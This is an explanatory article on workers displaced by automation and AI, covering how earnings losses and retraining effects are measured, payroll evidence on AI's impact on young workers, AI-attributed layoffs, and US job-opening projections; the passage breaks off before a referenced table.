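# Retraining workers displaced by automation: the pressures behind it and the evidence that it works

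## What displacement, retraining and redeployment mean, and how a programme's effect is measured

Retraining teaches a new occupation to adults who already had one. Governments and employers pay for programmes that range from a few weeks in a classroom to two years at a college. The usual argument for retraining is that machines and software take over some jobs and change the skills that others need, while large cohorts of older workers are retiring from posts that someone has to fill. This argument predates the present wave of AI. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, partly out of concern for steelworkers who could not find work at similar pay after the mills changed their furnaces, as the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan recount in *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (2011). Economists still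 disagree about what such programmes achieve, largely because counting successful graduates does not measure a programme's effect.

### The terms, applied to one clerk

A hypothetical bookkeeping clerk has worked for the same wholesaler for 15 years and earns $48,000 a year. The wholesaler installs software that reads invoices and matches them to payments, then eliminates her job. She is now a displaced worker, meaning someone who lost a steady job because the employer closed, moved or cut the position, and not because of their conduct.

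The official American definition, used in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), is similar. It covers people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Workers with at least three years in the job count as long-tenured. The definition applies whether or not a machine was responsible, so the statistic includes both a clerk whose work went to software and a clerk whose firm lost its main customer.

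If the clerk takes a course to become a network technician, she is retraining, or reskilling, which means learning the skills of a different occupation. Had the wholesaler kept her and taught her to run the new software and chase the invoices it could not match, that would have been upskilling, or learning more within her present occupation. The two can overlap, and a bookkeeper who qualifies as an accountant has arguably done some of both.

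Redeployment is a displaced worker's move into a lasting job in another occupation or industry at pay near the old level. It is the result retraining is supposed to produce. Employers also use the word more narrowly, for a transfer within the firm. For a bookkeeper who lost her job at a wholesaler, a permanent technician's job at $46,000, close to her old pay, would count as redeployment. Six weeks on a reception desk would be too short to count. The same bookkeeping job at another wholesaler wouldn't count either, because her occupation and industry would be unchanged, though she might prefer it to the other two jobs.

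### What the loss of a long-held job costs

The best-known measurement comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, took a 5% sample of the state's workers and linked their quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 to records of how many people each employer had. They selected 6,435 people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, at a time when its workforce was at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. The records don't include the reason each person left, but someone who leaves a firm that has shrunk this much has probably not quit or lost the job through poor work. They compared these people with similarly long-serving workers who stayed with one employer through 1986.

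The basic calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the gap between two groups before an event from the gap after it. Workers who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79, in 1987 dollars, which was $2,804 less than workers who kept their jobs. In 1986 they earned $19,759, which was $8,008 less. The gap had widened by about $5,200, the estimated annual loss. Comparing only the displaced workers' own earnings in the two periods would have put the loss at about $2,100, because it leaves out how much their pay would have grown if they had kept their jobs.

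Across the whole sample, the loss was 39.6% of 1979 earnings in the first year after the job ended and 26.9% in the fifth, with little recovery after the third. If the losses continue to age 65, unemployment accounts for only about a quarter of the total, even assuming it caused every dollar lost in the first year and a half. The rest comes from lower pay in the jobs people found afterwards.

Two sampling choices shift these figures in opposite directions. Jacobson and colleagues dropped the roughly 25% of leavers who never again had earnings in Pennsylvania, since some had moved away or become self-employed; including them would have added about 15 percentage points to the loss. The comparison group included only workers who kept their jobs until 1986, which long-serving workers can't count on doing, and this makes the loss look larger. The word "permanent", often attached to the study,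 is also an extrapolation, because the records stop at most six and a half years after the job loss. Later work makes the extrapolation look reasonable. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, found that men in West Germany who lost stable jobs in mass layoffs during recessions earned about 15% less for at least 15 years.

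*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023, revised March 2026) found smaller losses in Sweden than those in Pennsylvania. It followed about 180,000 workers with at least three years' tenure through 21,000 workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. Their earnings were 24% below those of matched workers after one year and still 8% below after ten. Three differences from the Pennsylvania study may partly explain the smaller losses: the matched workers could later lose their own jobs, the displaced workers had shorter tenure, and the labour market was milder.

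Individual losses vary widely around the average. The tenth of workers whom Athey and colleagues predicted would lose most saw their earnings fall by almost half in the first year, roughly eight times the loss in the least affected tenth. The best rule they found for identifying the hardest-hit people from only two characteristics was to select older workers in routine occupations, such as a bookkeeping clerk laid off in her fifties.

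Workers' losses also vary by country. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same method for seven European countries and found that losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were three times as high as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer workers in the southern countries found another job. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1% of the workers who lost long-held jobs in 2023–25 were employed in January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

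### Why the loss lasts, and which part training could repair

The clerk knew which of the wholesaler's customers paid late and whose invoices contained mistakes, but that knowledge was worth nothing anywhere else. Her pay had risen with her years of service, and the wholesaler may also have paid everyone a little above the going rate. While she worked there, employers advertising for bookkeepers had begun to ask for experience with software she had never used.

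Researchers disagree about how much each of these causes matters. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied long-serving workers in Washington State who lost their jobs around the Great Recession, using employers' reports of hours and pay. Five years later, the workers' earnings were 16% lower, and about 70% of that loss came from lower hourly wages. They attributed 57% of the wage loss to the end of an unusually good match between worker and employer, 17% to moves to employers that paid everybody less, and 26% to direct effects of displacement, such as lost seniority or the stigma of having been laid off. Most of the workers had moved to employers with pay policies at least as generous as their old employer's.

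In Germany, by contrast, Schmieder and colleagues found that most of the wage loss came from workers moving to lower-paying employers. Bertheau and colleagues found that this move explained a substantial part of the loss in all seven countries they studied. Washington may be unusual, or American workers may lose something that European workers do not.

Outdated skills are the cause of earnings loss most relevant to retraining. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills required in each occupation had changed, and estimated that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. They argue that new jobs in the old occupation require skills that displaced workers lack, so these workers move to occupations that still use their existing skills but pay less. A short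 summary of the work, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, adds that workers from the occupations where computer and software requirements grew fastest lost the most, and suggests a role for retraining during unemployment.

The 45% is not directly comparable with the Washington percentages, because the two studies divide the same loss differently. If a bookkeeper takes shop work because she no longer qualifies for bookkeeping, one study attributes her loss to technological change, while the other would most likely attribute it to a lost match. Still, the studies give a rough idea of what training can do. It can supply missing skills, but it cannot restore 15 years of seniority or knowledge of one firm's customers. It can offset losses due to employers' pay policies only if it gets the worker hired somewhere that pays well.

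The Pennsylvania results support the same conclusion. In the fifth year, earnings were down 17% for displaced manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry, where their skills presumably still applied, and 38% for those who left manufacturing. If the two groups were otherwise alike, which the records cannot establish, being able to use existing skills reduced the loss substantially but still left a sizeable one.

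Training might still offset a loss of earnings without addressing its cause, by raising pay as any schooling does. Jacobson and colleagues estimated in a 2011 proposal that a worker who has lost 25% of her earnings would need about three academic years of full-time study to offset the loss.

### Finishing, being placed, earning more, changing occupation

Reports on training programmes use at least four measures of success, which are easily confused: completion, placement, earnings recovery and change of occupation. Suppose the clerk completes her technician's course. Completion reflects the teaching and her circumstances, but she may be no nearer to a job. If she then takes a job at a call centre, the programme records a placement, since many count any job found within some period, though she has not moved into the occupation she trained for and may earn $31,000. If she instead finds bookkeeping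 work at $50,000, her earnings have recovered, but the new skills may have had nothing to do with it. If she becomes a technician at $37,000, she has changed occupation but taken a considerable pay cut. Redeployment requires a new occupation, recovered earnings and some permanence together, and a programme can do well on one of these while failing on the others.

Placement rates need particular care because they don't show what would have happened without the programme. Suppose 1,000 laid-off clerks apply for a course with 500 places, and the organisers draw lots. Of the 500 who win a place, 400 enrol and 300 finish. A year later, 240 of the finishers have jobs, so the programme can truthfully advertise that 80% of its graduates are in work. Of the 200 who never started or dropped out, 110 have jobs, so 350 of the 500 who won a place, or 70%, are working.

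Of the 500 who lost the draw, 340 have found jobs by themselves, which is 68%. The programme therefore raised employment by two percentage points, or ten people. If each of the 400 enrolments cost $5,000, the programme spent $2 million for ten additional jobs, or $200,000 per job.

The 68% figure is plausible. Of the long-tenured American workers who lost sales and office jobs in 2023–25, 69.2% were in work again in January 2026, counting both those who had trained and those who hadn't. A course can also have a low placement rate and a large effect. If a course in a depressed town places only 45% of its entrants, but 30% would have found work without it, its effect is 15 points, and it is far more useful than the course with the higher placement rate.

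### Trials, offers and matched comparisons

The 500 clerks who lost the draw are a control group, comparable people who did not get the training. Researchers use their later record to estimate what the trainees would have done without it. This is a randomised trial because chance alone decided who was offered a place. The two groups are therefore alike on average in past pay, health and determination to find work, and in traits that no record contains, so a later difference between them comes from the offer or from luck.

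Chance differences between the groups can hide a small effect. With 500 people in each group, the uncertainty around the two-point effect runs from about minus four points to plus eight, so the trial could not show whether the course works. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual standard of significance, the organisers would need more than 8,000 people in each group.

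The comparison of everyone offered a place with everyone refused one gives the effect of the offer. It includes the 100 clerks who never turned up. Leaving them out looks natural but spoils the experiment, because the people who turn up are probably keener, or have fewer troubles at home, than those who do not, and nobody has removed the corresponding people from the control group. There is a legitimate way to get from the offer to the training itself:

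effect on those trained = effect of the offer ÷ (share trained among those offered − share trained in the control group)

Suppose the offer of training raised average earnings by $800 a year. If 80% of those offered a place enrolled and nobody in the control group trained, the effect on those who trained is $800 ÷ 0.8, or $1,000. If 20% of the control group paid for a similar course elsewhere, the divisor falls to 0.6 and the estimate rises to about $1,330. This estimate applies to the people who trained only because of the offer. Both estimates assume that the offer doesn't affect the earnings of people who ignore it. A finance ministry deciding whether to fund places will mostly want the effect of the offer, since some people will always fail to show up, while a clerk deciding whether to attend will want the effect of the training itself.

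The choice of control group also determines which effect a trial measures. Jacobson and colleagues describe an experiment in New Jersey. Officials required a random sample of unemployment insurance claimants with at least three years' tenure in their old jobs to attend a two-week job-search workshop, then referred a random sample of those participants to retraining. The workshop raised earnings by $450 over a year. The group also referred to retraining did not gain significantly more. If researchers had compared that group only with claimants who received neither, they might have attributed the workshop's effect to retraining.

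When training was not assigned by lottery, evaluators use a matched comparison. They search the records for untrained people who resemble each trainee in age, schooling, past occupation and pay, and use them as the control group. The Swedish study used this method to measure the effect of job loss rather than training. Athey and colleagues estimated each person's probability of displacement from a long list of characteristics of workers, workplaces and local labour markets, and matched three workers from surviving workplaces to each displaced one. The method rests on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, nothing unrecorded affects both who loses a job and what they would have earned. Athey and colleagues tested this assumption with other comparison groups, such as workers whose own workplaces closed later.

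The assumption is harder to believe for training, because people choose to enrol in a course, whereas a closure affects everyone who works there. They may enrol because they are ambitious or because an employer has already half-promised them a job, and tax records don't include either reason.

Trials and matched comparisons can both make a programme look successful when it has not changed total employment. A newly trained clerk may get a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have had, which economists call crowding out. If that jobseeker is in the control group, the error is doubled, because the comparison counts both the clerk's gain and the jobseeker's loss as effects of the training.

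The other recurring error comes from the dip in earnings before enrolment, which economists often name after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s. People tend to sign up for training soon after losing work or pay. Suppose the clerk's hours shrank in her last months at the wholesaler and she was then unemployed for a while, so she earned $30,000 in the year before the course. A year after it she earns $40,000, an apparent gain of $10,000. But the earnings of untrained clerks with the same history rose from $30,000 to $39,000 over the same period, because most people recover part of what they lost. The course therefore added $1,000, and she still earns $8,000 less than she used to.

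Matching does not fix this if the earnings records cover too few years. Someone who has earned $30,000 every year for a decade had the same earnings last year as the clerk, but will probably earn $30,000 again next year, so pairing the two brings back the false $10,000. Among the Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981, average earnings rose 26% after inflation, from $15,669 in 1982 to $19,759 in 1986, with no common programme behind the rise. If they had all taken a worthless course in 1982, a before-and-after comparison would have made it appear to raise earnings by about $4,000 a year.

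A baseline taken in the dip also distorts estimates of the original loss, but in the opposite direction, making the loss look smaller. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan calculated that their estimate would have been nearly 50% smaller if they had used only one year of earnings from before the job loss. A randomised trial avoids the problem because both groups enter it from the same low point. Without a trial, an evaluator needs earnings records that go back several years before anyone enrolled.

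## How far AI and automation have displaced workers in the United States

So far, AI seems to have displaced few American workers. In the three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, payroll employment kept growing even in the occupations most exposed to AI, though employers hired fewer people in their early twenties for those occupations. Earlier kinds of automation did displace workers, and studies of that displacement show what those workers lost and which part of that loss training might reduce.

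### The payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company serving firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The exposure ratings were based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. High exposure doesn't mean that jobs will disappear, since a tool that speeds up half of a worker's tasks may make employers more willing to hire that worker.

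Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence in the payrolls of economy-wide displacement.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main result is that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. That gap was 15% in July 2025. The study found nothing comparable among experienced workers, and among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

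The number of young people in an occupation can fall because firms hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their employers. That drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the gap comes from hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study of California's unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

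A 23-year-old whom no software company will hire needs a way into a first job. She is not a displaced worker, and a programme for displaced workers has little to offer her because she has no previous occupation to leave or salary to recover. Counting people like her as displaced by automation exaggerates the number of people such programmes could serve.

The hiring slowdown still matters to older workers choosing a new occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and complements knowledge gained through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, although this pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education. A 50-year-old who has just finished a programming course has codified knowledge of programming but little practice,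 much like a new graduate. The study groups workers by age, not years in the occupation, so it can't show whether employers treat such a person as experienced or as a beginner.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people bring to its model Claude, and classifies each use by whether the person hands the task over to the model or works on it with the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of handed-over work was associated with a fall of about 10% in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association weakened with age. Collaborative use was not associated with such a fall, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. A displaced worker comparing courses might learn more from this distinction than from an occupation's overall exposure to AI.

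### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The most damaging objection is that exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Young workers' employment growth differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

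They reply that AI is best at what formal schooling teaches, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. They therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also find a gap among occupations that employ few graduates. The reply is reasonable, but the range is wide and its lower end is weak evidence of an effect.

Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, so some decline was likely afterwards even without AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom explains 13 of those 30 points. The other 17 came after November 2022, by which time relative employment had already returned to its 2018–19 level.

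The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began falling between those dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate. They concede that their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects goods industries before 2020, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The SIEPR review notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier round of results, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline at that date, because the models available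 in 2022 could do far less.

Remote work might also explain part of the gap, since beginners learn less from colleagues who work from home. The economists Lambert and Schindler found in data from online professional profiles that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline and remote work no longer did.

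The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is also much smaller in a national survey. For young workers from 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points, within the margin of error, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights responses explains some of the difference, and counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap to nearly 5 points. ADP's payroll sample also overrepresents large firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small ones.

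Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm have become more sensitive to technical choices. With the sample rules they used in August 2025, the decline in the most exposed fifth has shrunk from about 11% to about 5% and is no longer statistically significant, though the decline in the next fifth has persisted. The 19% figure is therefore a fair description of the firms in the sample but probably too high for the whole country.

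None of this changes the finding about experienced workers, which other data support. According to the SIEPR review, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A general cooling of the labour market would produce both increases.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Layoff announcements make the displacement look more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers pay to help laid-off staff find work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). From January to November, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, or about 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same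 months of 2025.

AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts for the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, with the steepest fall in government. Even if AI caused every cut that employers attributed to it, those cuts would total about one American worker in a thousand for the year. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

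There are good reasons to doubt companies that attribute layoffs to AI. A company with falling sales would rather tell investors that it is modernising than that it has lost customers. The SIEPR review reports scepticism among economists and industry leaders, and attributes some of the layoffs to hiring too many people during the pandemic or to a need for cash to invest in AI. When a company cuts jobs to fund AI investment, AI has contributed to the layoffs, but no software has taken over the work. A laid-off worker's skills may be as much in demand as before, and she may need help finding a job more than training for a new occupation.

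An announced cut may also never become a layoff. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one of the reasons, but a company with several years to reach a target can make some of the cuts by not replacing people who retire. The monthly figures swing too widely to track AI's effect on jobs. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and almost 17 times as many in November, and the jump reflects the timing of announcements by a few large companies.

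The count can also be too low, because firms that stop hiring don't announce it. Human resources executives cited in the SIEPR review say AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring, which fits the payroll records. In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, says "we are not seeing" mass replacement of workers in the data.

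Surveys of a broad range of firms find that AI has had little effect on employment. In a Census Bureau survey described in the SIEPR review, 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and gains were as common as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Another study in the review found that employment at firms adopting AI grew by 10% in the following two years. This growth is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may be the most likely to adopt it, but it is hard to reconcile with widespread replacement of workers.

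### What earlier automation cost workers

The best measurement of what happens to employees when their own firm automates comes from the Netherlands. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch firms' accounts, which record how much each firm paid outside specialists for automation such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The records run from 2000 to 2016, so they don't cover generative AI.

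Firms tend to automate in bursts, so Bessen and colleagues looked for years in which automation made up at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs, and treated the largest of these spikes as the firm's automation event. They followed people who had worked at the firm for at least three years before the event and compared them with workers of similar tenure and past income in the same sector whose firms automated at another time. Firms that never automate would have made a poor comparison because their employment follows a different trend.

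Bessen and colleagues found that workers at automating firms lost wages equal to 9% of one year's earnings over five years. In the working paper, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) had put the loss at 10%, or about €4,000. They found that workers lost about 1% of their annual earnings in the year their firm automated and about 3% in the fifth year. In that fifth year, 12.5% of those still at an automating firm left it, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the whole period, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days out of work than the 82 expected for similar workers. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost wages.

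These are averages across all long-serving employees, most of whom presumably kept their jobs, so those who were pushed out must have lost far more than €4,000. Even allowing for that, automation did much less damage than a mass layoff. Bessen, Goos and colleagues concluded in an earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction*, that automation's effects were more gradual and that it displaced far fewer workers.

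Most of the lifetime loss among the displaced workers in Pennsylvania came from lower pay in later jobs, while the Dutch workers lost time in work and their daily pay when employed did not fall detectably. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because an average that includes everyone who stayed could hide a pay cut among the minority who left. If the difference is real, the Dutch workers mainly needed to find their next job sooner, and a long course that delays the search could make matters worse.

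Losses were larger for older and middle-educated workers and at smaller firms. Recently hired employees lost nothing on average, perhaps because they had less knowledge specific to the old way of working or because the firm had hired them with the new system in mind. Bessen and colleagues analysed heavy spending on computers in the same way and found that it caused no losses. Whether new technology displaces workers therefore depends on what it does, such as whether employees use it in their work or customers use it without them, as they do with a self-checkout.

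Automation can also hurt people who have already lost a job, by raising the requirements for getting a similar one. Braxton and Taska tracked the computer and software skills listed in job advertisements from 2007 to 2017. They found that workers who lost jobs in occupations where these requirements changed quickly had larger earnings losses, and that the difference came from those who left the occupation.

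This suggests that the bookkeeping clerk may have a cheaper option than training for a new career. If she cannot get another bookkeeping job because she has never used the software employers now ask for, a few months learning it might preserve more of her old pay than two years of training as a network technician. This only works while employers are still hiring bookkeepers. When the occupation is shrinking, updated skills help one clerk compete with another, but some clerks still have to leave the occupation.

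### Whether the need to retrain is continuous

Braxton and Taska found that software requirements grew quickly in some occupations and slowly in others over the same ten years, so a single rate of change for the whole workforce would mislead most workers. This pattern is less regular than the continuous change in skills that advocates of retraining often describe, in which every adult will need to retrain repeatedly.

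Automation reaches workplaces unevenly. Of the 35,567 Dutch firms whose accounts Bessen and colleagues studied, 71% had no burst of automation spending in the years for which there were records, 23% had one, and 6% had more than one. Many of the firms with no burst still spent something on automation every year, and their employees probably had to learn new systems from time to time. But learning a new system in a job one still holds is upskilling, and workers who do it continually may retrain only once in their working lives, or never.

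American payrolls don't show faster turnover either. Since 2022, workers at every level of AI exposure have become less likely to leave their employers. AI is improving quickly enough that this could change, and the widening gap for young workers may be an early sign. But the evidence up to mid-2026 doesn't support the claim that AI is already forcing American adults to change occupation more often.

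The World Economic Forum, for example, asks companies how much they expect their workers' skills to change over the coming years. These forecasts may influence what companies spend on training, but they measure only expectations. Job advertisements come closer to measuring actual change because they record what an employer asked for on a particular date, though an employer can add a software package to an advert without changing the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that generative AI may lead employers to post more vacancies they have little intention of filling, which will make recent adverts harder to interpret than those of 2007 to 2017.

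### Who would find displacement hardest

If AI does begin to displace experienced workers, exposure alone will not identify the people who need help. A lawyer and a filing clerk may both work in highly exposed occupations, but the lawyer probably has savings and a wider choice of other work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of this capacity to adapt for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce. It combines four characteristics of the people in each occupation:

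- their net liquid wealth, meaning savings they could draw on quickly
- how far their skills carry over to other occupations, with more weight on those that official projections expect to grow
- how densely populated their local labour markets are
- the share of them who are 55 or older

Workers in more exposed occupations tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that are highly exposed and in the bottom quarter for capacity. Most of them do clerical and administrative work. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals of the Mountain West and Midwest, where another office employer may be hard to find. Manning and Aguirre stress that the index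 doesn't predict who will lose a job.

The four characteristics help in different ways, and workers with high scores do not always have good prospects of finding new work. Savings let workers search longer without hardship, but in most of the studies Manning and Aguirre review, extra money had little effect on pay in the next job. Transferable skills have a more direct effect on earnings. In one study they cite, a 10-point increase in skill transferability was associated with earnings losses that were 1% to 4% smaller. In another, displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skills caught up within seven years to what they would have earned without being displaced, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. This is encouraging for retraining, though the workers who moved up may have been more capable to begin with.

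The index also averages over everyone in an occupation. A 30-year-old bookkeeper with savings in Chicago gets the same score as a 58-year-old bookkeeper without savings in a small town, although age and location were among the strongest predictors of losses in the Swedish closures. A programme that used the index to choose whom to help would still need to look at each applicant. The main version of the index lowers an occupation's score if many of its workers are over 55, but leaves out the share under 25 because the evidence on young workers' losses is mixed. An occupation can therefore score as highly adaptable even when its employers have almost stopped hiring beginners, including people who have just retrained for it.

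## Retiring cohorts and the jobs they leave open in the United States and Germany

Even occupations that software is shrinking need new workers every year, because some workers retire and others move to different work. Economists call these openings replacement demand, and they far outnumber openings from growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected about 19 million openings a year in the United States for 2024–34, though it expected the economy to add only about half a million jobs a year. How much these openings help displaced workers depends on which jobs people are leaving and what those jobs pay.

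### How an opening is counted

BLS's *Occupational openings and separations* gives the sum for each occupation:

openings = change in employment + exits from the labour force + moves to other occupations

A shrinking occupation still has openings if more workers leave it than posts disappear. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 workers this year and need 990 next year. If 40 workers leave the labour force and 50 move to other occupations, the 90 departures minus the 10 lost posts leave 80 openings. A worker who changes employers within the occupation doesn't add to the total, because she vacates one post and fills another.

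BLS tries to count only permanent departures from an occupation. Its *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a person must stay out of the labour force for at least four months in a row, or move to a different major occupational group, to count as having left. A bookkeeping clerk who becomes an accountant therefore counts, but one who becomes a secretary does not, because she stays within the office and administrative group. Labour force exits also include people who stop work for a time to study, so not all of them are retirements.

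The government's household survey includes too few people in many occupations to show reliably how often they leave. BLS therefore uses ten years of survey data to estimate how age, education, occupation, working hours and other characteristics affect a person's chance of leaving, then applies those estimates to the people now in each occupation. An older workforce raises the estimate of how many will leave the labor force but lowers the estimate of how many will switch occupations, because older workers rarely switch. The occupations with the most people near retirement therefore don't consistently have the most departures overall.

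The estimate of moves is based on survey questions that cover a person's previous job but not why it ended. It therefore counts a clerk who lost her job and took work in a shop the same way as a clerk who left for a better job.

A count of openings covers only demand for workers, so it doesn't measure a shortage or a need for training. BLS doesn't project how many people will be available for each occupation, and some of those who fill the openings will already have the skills. Most people who change jobs also stay in their occupation: American employers made 68.9 million hires in 2018, when projected occupational openings were 19.7 million a year.

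### The official projections for 2025–35

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (August 2026) forecasts that employment will grow by 5.9 million jobs over the next decade, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. That is a 3.5% increase, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. An ageing population and lower immigration slow the growth of the labour force. Immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs added between 2014 and 2024, according to the economist Dean Baker in *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*.

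Ageing also raises the demand for care. BLS expects private health care and social assistance to add more than 2.2 million jobs, about 37% of all new jobs. It projects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides alone (Axios, *The top-growing jobs in the country*, 2026). BLS expects office and administrative occupations to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group, and gives automation, including AI, as a cause.

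These figures depend on stated assumptions, two of which matter a great deal for AI. BLS assumes full employment in 2035, so its method cannot project mass unemployment, whatever AI does. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau generally adjusts for new technology only where it has convincing evidence of a change. AI systems have improved faster than earlier office software did, but the payroll records suggest that experienced workers' employment has so far changed slowly.

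BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published with the projections, sorts occupations into four levels of AI exposure. Its theoretical ratings are based on AI no more capable than the systems of mid-2023, so a worker who uses it to choose a training course is relying partly on old information.

Projections for single occupations can change a lot in a year. BLS projected that the number of general secretaries and administrative assistants would fall by 30,800 from 2024 to 2034. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which covers 2025–35, projects a fall of 114,100. In the same table, BLS projects declines of 3.5% for computer user support specialists and 4.1% for network and computer systems administrators. Both occupations are close to the network technician's job for which the hypothetical bookkeeping clerk was training. If her course lasts two years, BLS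 will revise its projections twice before she finishes.

### When retirement can absorb a cut

Bookkeeping is a good test of whether an occupation can shrink without layoffs. BLS's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects that employment will fall from 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, a loss of 85,600, or about 8,560 a year. Yet the bureau also expects 144,100 openings a year. Adding the annual job loss to the openings implies that about 152,700 clerks leave the occupation each year, which is a tenth of the workforce and about 18 for every job lost.

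As a rough estimate, if clerks' ages were spread evenly from 25 to 65 and everyone retired at 65, one in 40 (2.5%) would retire each year. That is about 37,000 people, more than four times the number of posts lost, so retirement alone could absorb the whole projected cut. The real share may well be higher, because the average age in this example is 45, whereas Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* gives an average of 49 in 2024.

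In general, fewer jobs must be cut each year than workers retire. Some clerical occupations probably don't meet this condition. The table applies the same 2.5% to four of them, using BLS job numbers.

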